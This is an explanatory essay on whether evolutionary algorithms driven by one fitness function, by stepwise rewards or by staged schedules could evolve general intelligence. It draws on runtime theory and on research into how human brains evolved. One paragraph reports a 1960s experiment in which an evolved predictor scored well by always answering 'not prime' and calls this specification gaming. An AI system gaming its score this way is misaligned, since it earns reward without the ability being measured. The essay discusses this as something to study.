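# Can a single fitness function evolve general intelligence? Evolutionary algorithms, staged selection and the design of simulations

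## The argument for evolving machine intelligence, and the objection about fitness

An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modelled on natural selection. A computer keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes randomly varied copies of them, scores the copies, and lets the better-scoring ones leave more descendants. Engineers use such algorithms for design problems, but some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed using them to create machine intelligence. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, so a similar process on fast enough computers might produce machine intelligence even if nobody understood how intelligence works. One obstacle is the amount of computing this would take. Another is that nobody knows what fitness function, the rule that scores each candidate, to use, and perhaps no single rule would work.

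General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task, including tasks that a system did not meet during selection or training. The emphasis on breadth follows Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which turned the common features of experts' informal definitions into a formal measure. *Safe Superintelligence* quotes Shane Legg's 2008 wording, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The emphasis on learning is closer to a definition by Wang, reviewed in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), that describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Unfamiliar tasks cause most of the difficulty, because a fitness function scores only the tasks included in it.

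Developers train today's strongest AI systems by gradient descent rather than evolution. Gradient descent calculates how to change each adjustable number in a neural network to improve a score. The score is first based on how well the network predicts text, and then on whether it gives good answers and completes tasks.

### One generation, worked by hand

*A Genetic Algorithm By Hand* reproduces a small example from a textbook by David Goldberg. The task is to find the whole number between 0 and 31 whose square is largest. The answer is obviously 31, which makes it easy to see how the algorithm works.

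Each candidate is a string of five binary digits. Eiben and Smith's textbook chapter *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?* calls this string the genotype, the encoding that the search copies and alters. The number it encodes is the phenotype, the candidate as it appears in the original problem. The fitness function squares the phenotype. Coin tosses determined the four starting strings.

| Genotype | Phenotype | Fitness | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
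|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 1.23 | 1 |

Selection works like a weighted roulette wheel. Each string gets a slice of the wheel proportional to its share of the four scores' total, 1,170, and four spins pick the parents. The string for 24 came up twice, and the string for 8 did not come up.

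To create variation, the algorithm next pairs the parents at random and swaps the digits after a random cutting point in each pair. Cutting 01101 and 11000 after the fourth digit gives 01100 and 11001. Cutting the other copy of 11000 and 10011 after the second digit gives 11011 and 10000. Mutation, the other source of variation, flips each digit with a probability of one in a thousand, and in this generation it flipped none. The new strings stand for 12, 25, 27 and 16. Their scores total 1,754, and the best candidate is now 27, up from 24. The loop then returns to scoring and repeats until some candidate is good enough or the computing budget runs out.

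The best solution, 31, is 11111 in binary, and the lowest scorer in the new generation, 01100, is the only string left with a 1 in the middle position. That string has about a 70 percent chance of not being selected in the next four spins, after which only a lucky mutation could bring the middle 1 back. More generally, Eiben and Smith explain that weak candidates are allowed to breed now and then because a search that is too greedy gets stuck in a local optimum, a solution that beats everything near it but isn't the best overall.

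Still, this problem is very easy, because changing any 0 to a 1 makes the number larger, whatever the other digits are. Every step toward the answer therefore raises the score. Most problems lack that property. Whether a problem has it depends largely on the fitness function, which, in Eiben and Smith's phrase, "defines what improvement means".

Evolutionary algorithms are attractive partly because they need little more than a way to score each attempt. *The Basics*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* (2025) by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen, uses the example of a robot learning to fetch a ball. The programmer can measure how close each attempt came, as a distance in metres, and breed from the best without explaining how to fetch. There is no agreed equivalent of that distance for measuring general intelligence.

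### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had both argued from human evolution to the feasibility of human-level AI. Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, split this line of thought into two arguments. One uses evolution only as evidence that the problem is not too difficult, and leaves engineers free to solve it by any method. The other, which they call the "argument from evolutionary algorithms", proposes to run the search itself. In paraphrase:

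1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough for genetic algorithms (evolutionary algorithms of the kind just described) to match, on a human timescale, the total optimisation power that natural selection applied in our ancestry.
4. So, before long, people will be able to get results comparable to some of evolution's by running genetic algorithms, including systems with human-level intelligence.

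By human-level they mean matching or exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes that evolution produced human intelligence, but how hard this was for evolution is more contentious. On the "non-hard" view, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. On the rival view, workable designs are so rare that evolution needs extraordinary luck to find one. The existence of humans cannot settle the matter, because any species able to ask the question will find that its own ancestors evolved intelligence.

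Shulman and Bostrom grant both premises for the sake of argument, but write that the argument "needs one additional premise", which is that there is sufficient computing power. They estimate that simply repeating evolution is far out of reach, so the argument depends on how much more efficient an engineer's search could be than natural evolution.

An engineer could save computation through the choice of fitness function. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and an engineer could leave those out. Where natural selection gets stuck, an engineer could supply "a smooth progression of increasingly difficult intelligence tests". Shulman and Bostrom also find it plausible that evaluating a candidate with an adequate fitness function could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain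 for a lifetime, and that an artificial environment built to favour abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of the ancestral one.

All of this is reasonable if somebody can write the tests. Shulman and Bostrom cite earlier work by Legg on the promise of such tests, but their estimate doesn't include a design for them. They acknowledge early on that the problem depends on unknown facts, including whether the fitness landscape (the way scores rise and fall across possible designs) favours hill-climbing, but they never include that unknown among their premises.

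The argument needs the further premise that selection can be aimed at intelligence at least as well as natural selection was, if only by accident. Without it, the conclusion does not follow, because the amount of optimisation power does not determine the result by itself. If all the selection in Earth's history were applied to the squaring problem, the output would still be the number 31.

A defender could answer that nature had no written fitness function either. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), which favours growing AI in artificial ecologies over optimising it, emphasises that evolution produced the brain without an objective function, reward model or gradient descent, and that the environment alone did the selecting. On this view, one should build a simulated world where candidates survive and reproduce or fail to, and never write a score. This is usually called implicit fitness.

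The reply is fair, but it demands a lot of computing power. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution took place in a physically realistic world that already existed, while a simulator has to compute one, and that complete microphysical accuracy would make the computation infeasible. They think such accuracy is unnecessary, and they are probably right. But whoever simplifies the world has to decide which of its features to keep, and that requires some idea of which features selected for intelligence. Knowledge about selection can replace computing power, and to some extent the reverse is true, but an argument that lacks both is weak.

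### leplen's objection

A commenter called leplen put this clearly in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a thread that KatjaGrace opened on the web forum LessWrong to discuss Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had compared the cost of repeating evolution with what a successful programme might be worth, which he put at about $500 billion. Another commenter, torekp, added that an artificial search has an advantage over nature because it can tie reproduction directly to performance on an intelligence test, but neither torekp nor Christiano explained where the test would come from.

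leplen replied that it wasn't clear computation was the limiting factor, and that estimating it meant quantifying what was arguably the easiest part of the problem. leplen thought the main question was whether anyone can design "a series of fitness functions capable of guiding a randomly evolving algorithm" to general intelligence. leplen suggested that a mixture of cooperation and competition with equally intelligent humans had set off a kind of arms race in human evolution, but said nobody really knows the fitness function that produced human intelligence. leplen also asked what series of problems would let general intelligence beat specialised algorithms, and whether the simulated creatures would have time to learn before they were scored.

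One of leplen's objections was that the estimates covered simulating neurons but left out the fitness function. This is only half right, at least for the 2012 paper. Shulman and Bostrom count neurons because scoring a candidate would probably mean running its brain, but they acknowledge that their count leaves out bodies and surroundings.

The question about specialists is harder to answer. Suppose a fitness function adds up the scores on ten fixed tasks. A candidate with ten built-in tricks can score as well as one that works out each task afresh, and it will usually do so sooner and with simpler mechanisms. Shulman and Bostrom note that in biology, greater intelligence can use more energy and slow down maturation, and that a short life leaves little time to benefit from learning. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) goes further and argues that general intelligence is "wasteful" in stable,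 predictable environments. That argument comes from evolutionary biology, not from experiments with algorithms, but it applies easily to algorithms too, because if the ten tasks never change, a general learner has no new tasks on which to outperform the specialist.

So the tasks would have to vary enough that no fixed set of tricks could solve them all, which is why leplen's question about learning time matters. Testing at the moment of creation selects for instinct, while testing after a period of practice on something new selects for the ability to learn, although each evaluation then takes longer. Even a good score doesn't establish that the ability behind it is general. Shulman and Bostrom observe that chess programs beat humans at chess, but their algorithms do not adapt easily to other cognitive tasks.

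An early experiment shows how a sensible-looking fitness function can select for very little. In the 1960s, researchers in evolutionary programming hoped to reach intelligence through prediction, because they thought a creature must predict its surroundings to adapt to them. *Popular Evolutionary Algorithm Variants*, a set of lecture slides based on Eiben and Smith's textbook, describes one of their tests. Small abstract machines read the whole numbers in order and predicted whether the next one would be prime. The researchers gave one point for each correct prediction and penalized machines with too many internal states. After 202 inputs, the best machine had a single state and always answered "not prime".

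That answer is right about 77 percent of the time over such a range, since primes are a minority and become rarer as numbers grow. The machine scored well without being able to tell primes from other numbers, which AI researchers now call specification gaming. The slides still count the experiment as a proof that simulated evolution can create good solutions to an intelligent task, which seems generous. But the experiment does not show that prediction is a bad thing to select for. A scoring rule that gave more credit for spotting a prime would have made the constant answer less successful.

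leplen's comment is a set of questions, then, and proves nothing about whether a suitable series of functions exists. It does put the burden on the right premise.

### Three claims inside the objection

The word "series" in leplen's question covers several ideas, and people who doubt that one fitness function is enough may have any of three claims in mind:

- A goal-only fitness function, one that rewards the finished ability and nothing on the way to it, will fail.
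- The search must reward intermediate steps.
- The selection pressures must change over time.

A fitness function can measure the goal correctly and still fail to guide evolution. Under a goal-only function, the ball-fetching robot scores one point if it brings the ball back and zero otherwise. A population of random controllers will almost certainly all score zero, so selection has no basis for preferring one controller to another. General intelligence looks like a much harder case of the same problem, since no random program comes close to passing a broad test of reasoning.

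If the programmer scores distance to the ball instead, partial success counts, but there is still only one fitness function, and it stays the same in every generation. Intelligence could perhaps be selected for in the same way, using a fixed exam with questions that range from trivial to very hard and the total mark as fitness. The "smooth landscape of pure intelligence tests" that Shulman and Bostrom mention could take this form. If such an exam worked, one fitness function would be enough, even if selecting on the goal alone were useless and intermediate rewards were indispensable.

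Those who think the selection pressures must change propose rewarding skills in stages. The programmer might reward walking first, then approaching the ball, then gripping it, with each stage starting from the population that the last one produced. This is staged evolution, and the list of stages, with their order and length, is its schedule. The argument for it must be that a fixed fitness function can fail even when it rewards every useful step, perhaps because the easiest way to earn early rewards is with tricks that don't help later.

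However, selection pressure can change while the written rule stays the same. Once every candidate passes the easy questions in the fixed examination, only the harder ones separate them, so the demands on the population rise without anyone editing the test. The same happens under a rule such as "beat the other candidates", because the opponents also improve. Whether this counts as one fitness function or many is partly a matter of definition, but a designer who must write the schedule by hand has much more work to do.

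The later sections examine each claim separately, because evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another. If a staged run succeeds where a goal-only run fails, the goal-only function was inadequate, but the stages may not have been necessary, since a fixed function that rewarded the same steps might have done as well. To support the claim about change, an experiment has to test that fixed function too, with the same amount of computing.

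## Which pressures produced intelligence in nature

Natural selection looks like a very simple fitness function, in which only the number of descendants an organism leaves counts. If it is a single fitness function, then one was enough to produce human intelligence, and leplen did not need to ask for a series of them.

### What biologists mean by fitness

In the squaring example, each string had a score before it had any copies, and the score determined how many copies to expect. Animals have no such score. They have offspring, and biologists work out fitness from those. Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, defines an individual's relative fitness as its descendants' share of the next generation divided by its own share of the present one. The change that natural selection makes in any heritable trait is then:

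change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness

If taller animals leave more offspring, the covariance is positive and the population gets taller. The equation also holds for fur colour or memory, and for selection in either direction, so by itself it doesn't predict which traits will spread.

Counting offspring gets more complicated when relatives help each other. A worker ant may leave no offspring, yet ants have thrived. The biologist William Hamilton's solution was inclusive fitness, and *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* (Wild and West, 2026) describes how to calculate it. An individual's inclusive fitness is the number of its own offspring, minus those it owes to its particular neighbours, plus the effect of its behaviour on the offspring of others, weighted by relatedness (one half for full siblings, one eighth for cousins). The subtraction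 avoids counting the same offspring for both the parent and the helper. Under Hamilton's rule, which follows from this, selection favours helping when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* the number the recipient gains and *r* their relatedness. For example, selection favours giving up one offspring to help a full sibling if the sibling gains more than two.

Biologists talk about inclusive fitness as if it were a goal, although nothing in nature calculates it and then assigns offspring accordingly. Gardner calls it the thing that individuals appear designed to maximise, and researchers get good predictions by asking what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise it. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* adds the condition that the effects of social behaviour are additive.

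Biologists disagree about which quantity organisms appear to maximise. Fromhage and Jennions proposed an alternative to Hamilton's inclusive fitness, called "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the help an individual receives. Wild and West reply that the alleged problems with Hamilton's version rest on a misunderstanding, and that the alternative doesn't predict the direction of selection on its own. Their case looks strong, but programmers don't need to have this argument, because the fitness function of an evolutionary algorithm is written in its code.

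### The rewards keep changing

Before the Industrial Revolution, most peppered moths in England were pale, which hid them from birds on pale bark. When soot darkened the trees, dark moths became the most common. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became the most common again. The fittest moths always left the most descendants, but the colour that made them fit changed twice.

Other organisms can also change the rewards. *Causes of maladaptation* describes algae that adapted to warmer water faster than *Daphnia*, the small crustaceans that eat them. The evolved algae were harder to exploit, so the *Daphnia* became less well adapted to their food supply. Gardner gives an example within a single species. If selfish individuals leave more offspring than their generous neighbours, selfishness spreads. Everyone then has more selfish neighbours, so average fitness falls even though selection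 favoured the fitter individuals throughout.

In experiments at Lehigh University, described by Massive Science, yeast evolved until its own ancestors had an advantage over it. Baker's yeast often carries a virus that produces a toxin against rival yeast and an antidote for its host, and the evolving yeast got worse at fighting with toxins. The toxin is little use against neighbours that all have the antidote, and once the toxin has gone, the yeast no longer needs the antidote. Each new type can beat the one just before it and still have no defence against the original's toxin.

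Natural selection is a single fitness function in the same sense that "beat the other candidates" is. An engineer could easily copy its rule, but the rule would be almost useless without surroundings in which intelligence helps organisms leave descendants. It is therefore important to know which surroundings made intelligence useful in this way for humans.

### Three accounts of the human brain

The human brain has tripled in size since the australopithecines, the early relatives of humans who lived in Africa up to about four million years ago and later, and is almost six times the size expected for a placental mammal as big as a human. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, divide the explanations into three groups:

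- Ecological accounts emphasise finding, storing and processing food.
- Social accounts emphasise other members of the species, as partners to work with or as rivals to outwit.
- Cultural accounts emphasise learning from others and teaching them, once a group has knowledge worth passing on. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, turned this idea into mathematical and computer models.

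All of them use brain size as a stand-in for intelligence, because skulls leave fossils and thoughts don't.

Researchers usually test these accounts by comparing living species, and the results are mixed. In *Why big brains?*, Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021) found consistent links between brain size and ecology in primates, especially diet, along with some evidence for sociality. In *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, Hardie and Cooney (2022) found that brain size across 1,886 bird species was associated with foraging and how chicks develop, while the social effects were the opposite of those expected under the social account. The pressures may also differ between regions of the same brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found that the distance primates travel each day, a proxy for foraging difficulty,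 was associated with larger size in both regions. Population density, a proxy for social difficulty, mattered about as much as travel for one region and had no significant effect on the other.

Correlations like these can't establish causes, because living in large groups might favour big brains or big brains might make large groups possible. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) add in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that human brain expansion happened in a single lineage, so it is effectively one data point, and that whatever enlarged other animals' brains may not have enlarged ours.

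### The 2018 model

González-Forero and Gardner tried to get around this with a model that predicts brain size in kilograms. It follows females who divide their energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, which bring in more energy through four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, against another individual, and as a pair against another pair. The amount of energy needed to maintain each tissue is taken from measurements of real humans. The growth strategy, which sets how much energy each tissue gets at each age, then evolves. They solved the model for mixtures covering the whole range of the four challenges and compared the resulting adults with real ones.

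The model best matched *Homo sapiens* when about 60 percent of the challenges individuals faced were ecological, 30 percent were cooperative, 10 percent were competition between groups and almost none were competition between individuals. These percentages don't measure how much each kind of challenge contributed to the human brain. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills and put less energy into their own brains. Competition between individuals enlarged brains under some assumptions, but it left bodies too small. Competition between groups could start an arms race when there was also plenty of cooperation, but the large brains didn't last. Rivals became so hard to beat that individuals did better by reproducing early than by growing large brains.

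The model counts against leplen's suggested arms race as an explanation of brain size, though not decisively. In the commentary *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) points out that the model leaves out cultural dynamics and that some results depend on details such as how skill turns into reproductive success. For example, human-sized brains evolved only when the benefits of additional skill stayed fairly large instead of quickly levelling off. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have had this effect, since a young person surrounded by knowledgeable adults always has more to learn. If so, other people were still essential, as teachers. Social life could also have shaped what human brains do without making them larger, a possibility González-Forero and Gardner raise for cooperation.

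### Growth without direct selection

The 2018 model calculated only the endpoint of evolution. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended it to follow the path over evolutionary time, and adult brains grew from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms. Selection was necessary for this increase. Out of a million random genotypes generated without evolution, under the conditions fitted to *Homo sapiens*, none developed a brain and body in the range of humans and their extinct relatives.

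Yet the model did not select directly for larger brains. Fertility is proportional to the amount of mature ovarian follicles, and the chance of survival is constant, so follicles are the only trait in the fitness formula. Larger brains evolved because the genetic changes that enlarged them also increased follicles later in life. Presumably, learning in childhood used a lot of energy but provided even more in adulthood. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles call the human brain size in this model a by-product of selection for fertility.

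The model's assumptions partly determine this result. The model leaves out benefits such as escaping from leopards, which would put the brain under direct selection. González-Forero acknowledges that one could add direct selection for cognitive ability, and presents the result as a possible reason why the human brain evolved, not an established one. The model also starts with brain tissue that can already learn and calculates only how much of it grows, so it can't show that selection for fertility would produce learning in the first place. Still, in the model, a single, unchanging fitness function that contains no measure of intelligence produces large brains, provided that the environment rewards skill.

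The starting point also mattered. Under the human mixture of challenges, one set of ancestral genes led to the complete loss of the brain. Human-sized brains evolved when González-Forero first ran the population under conditions fitted to *Australopithecus afarensis*, with much more cooperation and less reward for continued learning, and then switched to the human conditions. This is staged evolution, and the second stage seems to have needed ancestors with large bodies. But the two runs began with different genes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage. When all the challenges were ecological, brains expanded without a first stage, even from the ancestral genes that led to brain loss under the human mixture.

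### Stages in the evolution of cognition

Human brain growth is only the last part of how intelligence evolved, because our ancestors already had brains that could learn. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) begins much earlier, with the first nervous systems, and identifies five changes in computational architecture, which is roughly how information moves through a nervous system and the memory available to redirect it.

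| Architecture | Example | Flow of information | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | Hydra, jellyfish | Local links, with no brain | Habituation and simple associations |
| Centralized | Flatworms, nematodes | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the body | Combining the senses, learning about context |
| Recurrent | Insects | Loops back to earlier steps | Working memory, linking events separated in time |
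| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Several looping systems working in parallel | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective | Humans | The brain can represent and alter its own flow of control | Learning how to approach a task, efficient use of symbolic language |

Barron and colleagues think efficiency was the main driver of these changes. A recurrent network, for example, can pass information through the same neurons several times, where a one-way network would need extra layers. This saves energy if the loops use less energy than the extra layers would. At first, such a change may not have let the animals do anything new. The new abilities evolved later, in their descendants.

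If that is right, it is a problem for anyone who plans to breed from the top scorers on an intelligence test. The first recurrent brain would have scored no higher than its predecessors. It would have done better under a fitness function that also penalised energy use, which has no obvious connection with intelligence. Barron and colleagues admit that such explanations are speculative, since brains don't fossilise, and offer them as accounts of how the transitions could have happened.

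The stages may belong to the way researchers describe the history rather than to the history itself, since other researchers divide it differently. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished four kinds of creature. The first adapts by natural selection alone, and the others add conditioning, then internal models, then language and social modelling. Ginsburg and Jablonka describe five transitions in learning, and *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* divides the early part of the history by changes in structural complexity. Barron and colleagues complain that many such lists favour whatever seems special about humans, or explain a change by benefits that arrived only later. Their own list avoids the second mistake, but the number of transitions in it is partly a choice, because they say that many structural changes might qualify and that they chose five they think especially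 important.

The order of the transitions is harder to dismiss, because Barron and colleagues argue that recurrence is powerful only when a centralized network already exists for the loops to run through. If so, the earlier architecture was a stepping stone, an intermediate form from which small changes could reach the later one. This supports the idea that some structures had to come before others. It doesn't show that the selection pressures had to change, because on this account much the same pressure, to do the same job with less energy, acted in every transition.

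### Birds, mammals and octopuses

Complex cognition evolved separately in several lineages, which gives some idea of how specific the path to it has to be. The ancestors of birds and mammals split more than 300 million years ago, and those of octopuses and vertebrates more than 500 million years ago. Some crows make tools, and octopuses can learn to open jars.

In mammals, much of complex cognition happens in the neocortex, a sheet of neurons arranged in layers. The corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, is organised in clusters instead. Barron and colleagues think the two probably still have equivalent computational architectures, and they put octopuses and their relatives in the same category as vertebrates.

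Birds and mammals are weaker evidence than octopuses that intelligence can evolve independently, because their last common ancestor already had a vertebrate brain. Octopuses evolved much more of their intelligence separately. They are also mostly solitary, and many live for only a year or two, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that flexible behaviour requires a busy social life or a long childhood. An engineer who wanted something as clever as an octopus would probably not need to reproduce the evolution of primates.

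Many evolutionary routes may lead to clever animals, but very few to general intelligence. Barron and colleagues recognise the reflective architecture only in humans, so there is no second lineage to compare. Cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on the knowledge of the last, is also highly developed only in humans. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Denton and colleagues suggesting that several separate barriers hinder cumulative culture.

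### What a brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass and uses about 20 percent of its energy. A brain has to add enough surviving offspring to make up for the energy it uses, and there are usually ways to produce them that take less energy. "Most organisms are brainless but thriving," McElreath writes. Barron and colleagues note that a nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and that honeybees can find their way around after a few short learning flights.

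Selection can also shrink brains. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* (Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) reports smaller brains at high elevation in two families of rodents and connects this with the energy that brains consume. According to González-Forero and Gardner, the naked mole rat is the most specialised cooperative breeder among mole rats and has the smallest brain for its body size. This fits their finding that cooperation reduces the need for an energy-intensive brain.

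*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* makes a broader argument based on survival. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything like general intelligence. The comparison is uneven because horseshoe crabs are a group of species and *Homo sapiens* is only one, and natural selection doesn't reward a lineage for its age. The paper also cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild. But the horseshoe crabs' long survival makes it hard to believe that selection pushes every lineage toward intelligence given enough time.

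The designer of a simulated world decides how much energy a brain uses. If brains used none, a major source of selection against them would disappear, but so would the pressure for efficiency that, according to Barron and colleagues, produced the new architectures. If brains used too much, the population could end up with no brains at all. In González-Forero's model, human-sized brains can evolve when a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy to maintain as a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Changing just one of the model's key settings, which include the energy needed for tissue, learning and memory, can make brain size collapse.

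## Why selecting only for the final goal fails

A fitness function that rewards only the final goal, unlike fertility in González-Forero's model of brain growth, gives selection no differences in fitness to act on until some candidate succeeds. Nobody can calculate how long a search for general intelligence would take under such a function, but mathematicians can calculate the time for searches over strings of binary digits, sometimes exactly.

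### Four ways to score the same string

Many of their results concern the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which has one parent, a string of *n* bits, and makes one offspring per step. It copies the parent, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. On average one bit flips per step, but more than a third of the copies are unchanged, and very rarely a copy differs in every bit. *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms* (Lehre and Oliveto, 2017) measures running time by how many times the algorithm computes a score, since scoring usually takes far more work than copying.

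Suppose the goal is the string of all 1s. The four functions below all give that string the highest score and differ only in how they score other strings.

| Fitness function | Score | Expected steps, long strings | Expected steps, 40 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | Number of 1s | *e n* ln *n* | At most 465 |
| LeadingOnes | Number of 1s before the first 0 | 0.86 *n*² | 1,370 |
| Needle | 1 for the goal, 0 for anything else | 1.58 × 2ⁿ | 1.7 trillion |
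| Trap | Highest for the goal, otherwise higher the more 0s there are | Proportional to *n*ⁿ | About 10⁶⁴ |

*Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) collects the results for OneMax, the needle and the trap. *Improved Fixed-Budget Results via Drift Analysis* (2020) gives an exact formula for LeadingOnes. The last column comes from setting *n* to 40.

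OneMax is easy because turning any 0 into a 1 raises the score. Lehre and Oliveto show that if *z* zeros remain, the chance of an improvement in the next step is at least *z*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. For a 40-bit string, that is about 18 percent with 20 zeros left and about 1 in 109 with one left. Adding up the waiting times for every value of *z* gives *en*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), or 465 steps for 40 bits.

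Under LeadingOnes, the score improves only when the algorithm flips the first 0 and leaves all the 1s before it unchanged. The bits after that 0 have no effect on the score. About half of them are already 1 by chance when the search reaches them, so it needs only about *n*/2 improvements.

The goal-only function is called the needle function (as in "needle in a haystack"). Every string except the goal scores 0, so the algorithm accepts every copy and the string wanders at random. A cleverer algorithm would barely help. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (2018) proves that any search that learns only from scores needs at least (2ⁿ + 1)/2 tries on average to find the needle, the same as checking strings one by one without repeats. For 40 bits, that is about 550 billion tries.

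The trap is a deceptive fitness function. Selection drives the string toward all 0s, and from there a copy reaches the goal only if every bit flips, which has a probability of 1/*n*ⁿ. Random guessing, without any selection, would be about 10⁵² times faster. Novelty search, which rewards behaviour for being new instead of good, is one proposed remedy for deception.

According to *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011), the (1+1) algorithm solves OneMax at least as fast as any other function with a single best string. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) describes the trap as the hardest such function. Knowing which candidate is best therefore gives almost no indication of how long the search will take.

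The (1+1) algorithm is a very crude form of evolution, with no population and no mating, and this sometimes makes it much slower. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) describes a function, designed by Jansen and Wegener, that a genetic algorithm with crossover solves in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Algorithms that use only standard mutation almost always need exponential time on it. But crossover can't make the search for a needle fast, because the lower limit on search time holds for every algorithm.

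### Five blocks of eight bits

Suppose the programmer knows that the 40-bit target consists of five 8-bit blocks. If only the complete target earns a reward, random drawing takes 2⁴⁰ tries on average, or about 1.1 trillion. A staged search scores only the first block in stage 1. An 8-bit block has 256 possible values, so finding it at random takes 256 tries on average. The programmer then freezes that block and starts on the second. Finding all five takes 5 × 256 = 1,280 tries on average.

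A search using five fitness functions has achieved in about a thousand draws what a search using one could not achieve in a billion. However, a fair comparison would use a fixed function that rewards the same steps as the five.

Such a function simply counts finished blocks. Each step picks one of the five blocks at random, redraws it, and keeps the change unless the count falls. If *k* blocks are unfinished, the step picks one of them with probability *k*/5 and completes it with probability 1/256, so the average wait for the next block is 1,280/*k* draws. The total is

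1,280 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 2,900.

The unchanging function takes about 2.3 times as long as the schedule, because it wastes draws on blocks that are already finished. But it is almost 400 million times faster than the goal-only function, so nearly all of the improvement comes from rewarding intermediate steps rather than from changing the function.

Search with a more detailed score can be faster than staged search. OneMax counts the correct bits, and with this score the (1+1) algorithm reaches a 40-bit target in at most 465 steps on average. Staged search slows down quickly as the blocks get larger. With two blocks of 20 bits, it needs about 2.1 million draws.

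Researchers call the block-counting function Royal Road. *Level-Based Analysis of Genetic Algorithms for Combinatorial Optimization* (2015) defines a version in which the score is the number of blocks that contain only 1s. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland, who proposed the principles behind these functions, expected a genetic algorithm to do well on them because mating could combine blocks that different parents had completed. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* reports that the genetic algorithm lost to a simple hill climber, which alters one string and keeps the changes that do no harm. One cause was "hitchhiking". When a string with a finished block leaves many descendants, the wrong digits near that block spread with it and slow the discovery of other blocks. So rewarding the right steps doesn't guarantee that a population will make good use of them.

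The example also assumes that we know where each block begins and ends and can finish each one independently. Nobody has a list of such blocks for general intelligence. The arithmetic supports the claim that the search must reward intermediate steps, but it doesn't show which steps to reward.

### Writing a schedule as one function

A single function can reproduce any schedule if it can take extra inputs. Suppose stage 1 lasts 1,000 generations and stage 2 follows. Let F(*x*, *t*) be the stage 1 score of candidate *x* when the generation number *t* is at most 1,000, and its stage 2 score afterwards. If the switch depends on how well the population is doing, the function needs the history of the run as an input instead of the generation number.

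One function is always enough in this sense, but the claim is then trivial, and the designer still has to invent every stage and decide when each one ends. Scores from different stages also can't be compared directly, because two candidates with the same score in generations 900 and 1,100 have passed different tests.

Sometimes the extra inputs are unnecessary because the candidate shows which stage it has reached. LeadingOnes is a 40-stage schedule of this kind. *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima* (2018) uses the same construction with blocks, where progress on a block counts only after all earlier blocks are complete. A single fixed rule then sets the order of the stages.

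Mutations can still damage finished blocks, however, and the search has to discard every copy in which this happens. *Fourier Analysis Meets Runtime Analysis* (2023) gives the exact slowdown. If *k* bits are finished and the mutation rate is *p*, completing the next block takes 1/(1 − *p*)ᵏ times as long as it would with no finished bits to protect. With 32 of 40 bits finished and a mutation rate of 1/40, the last block takes 2.25 times as long. For a robot or a simulated animal, the programmer would also have to retest all the old skills in every generation.

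A fixed rule of this kind also cannot replace every schedule. If stage 1 ranks candidate A above candidate B and stage 2 ranks B above A, no function of the candidate alone can agree with both. The peppered moths went through such a reversal. Reversals could be useful in a designed search too. An early stage might reward a temporary aid, such as a wide, stable stance in a robot learning to balance, that the robot must give up later. A fixed rule that requires candidates to keep every earlier achievement would reject the robots that gave up the aid. If the path to general intelligence includes such reversals, selection pressures do have to change, but none of the bit-string problems above contains one.

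### Extra rewards that leave the goal unchanged

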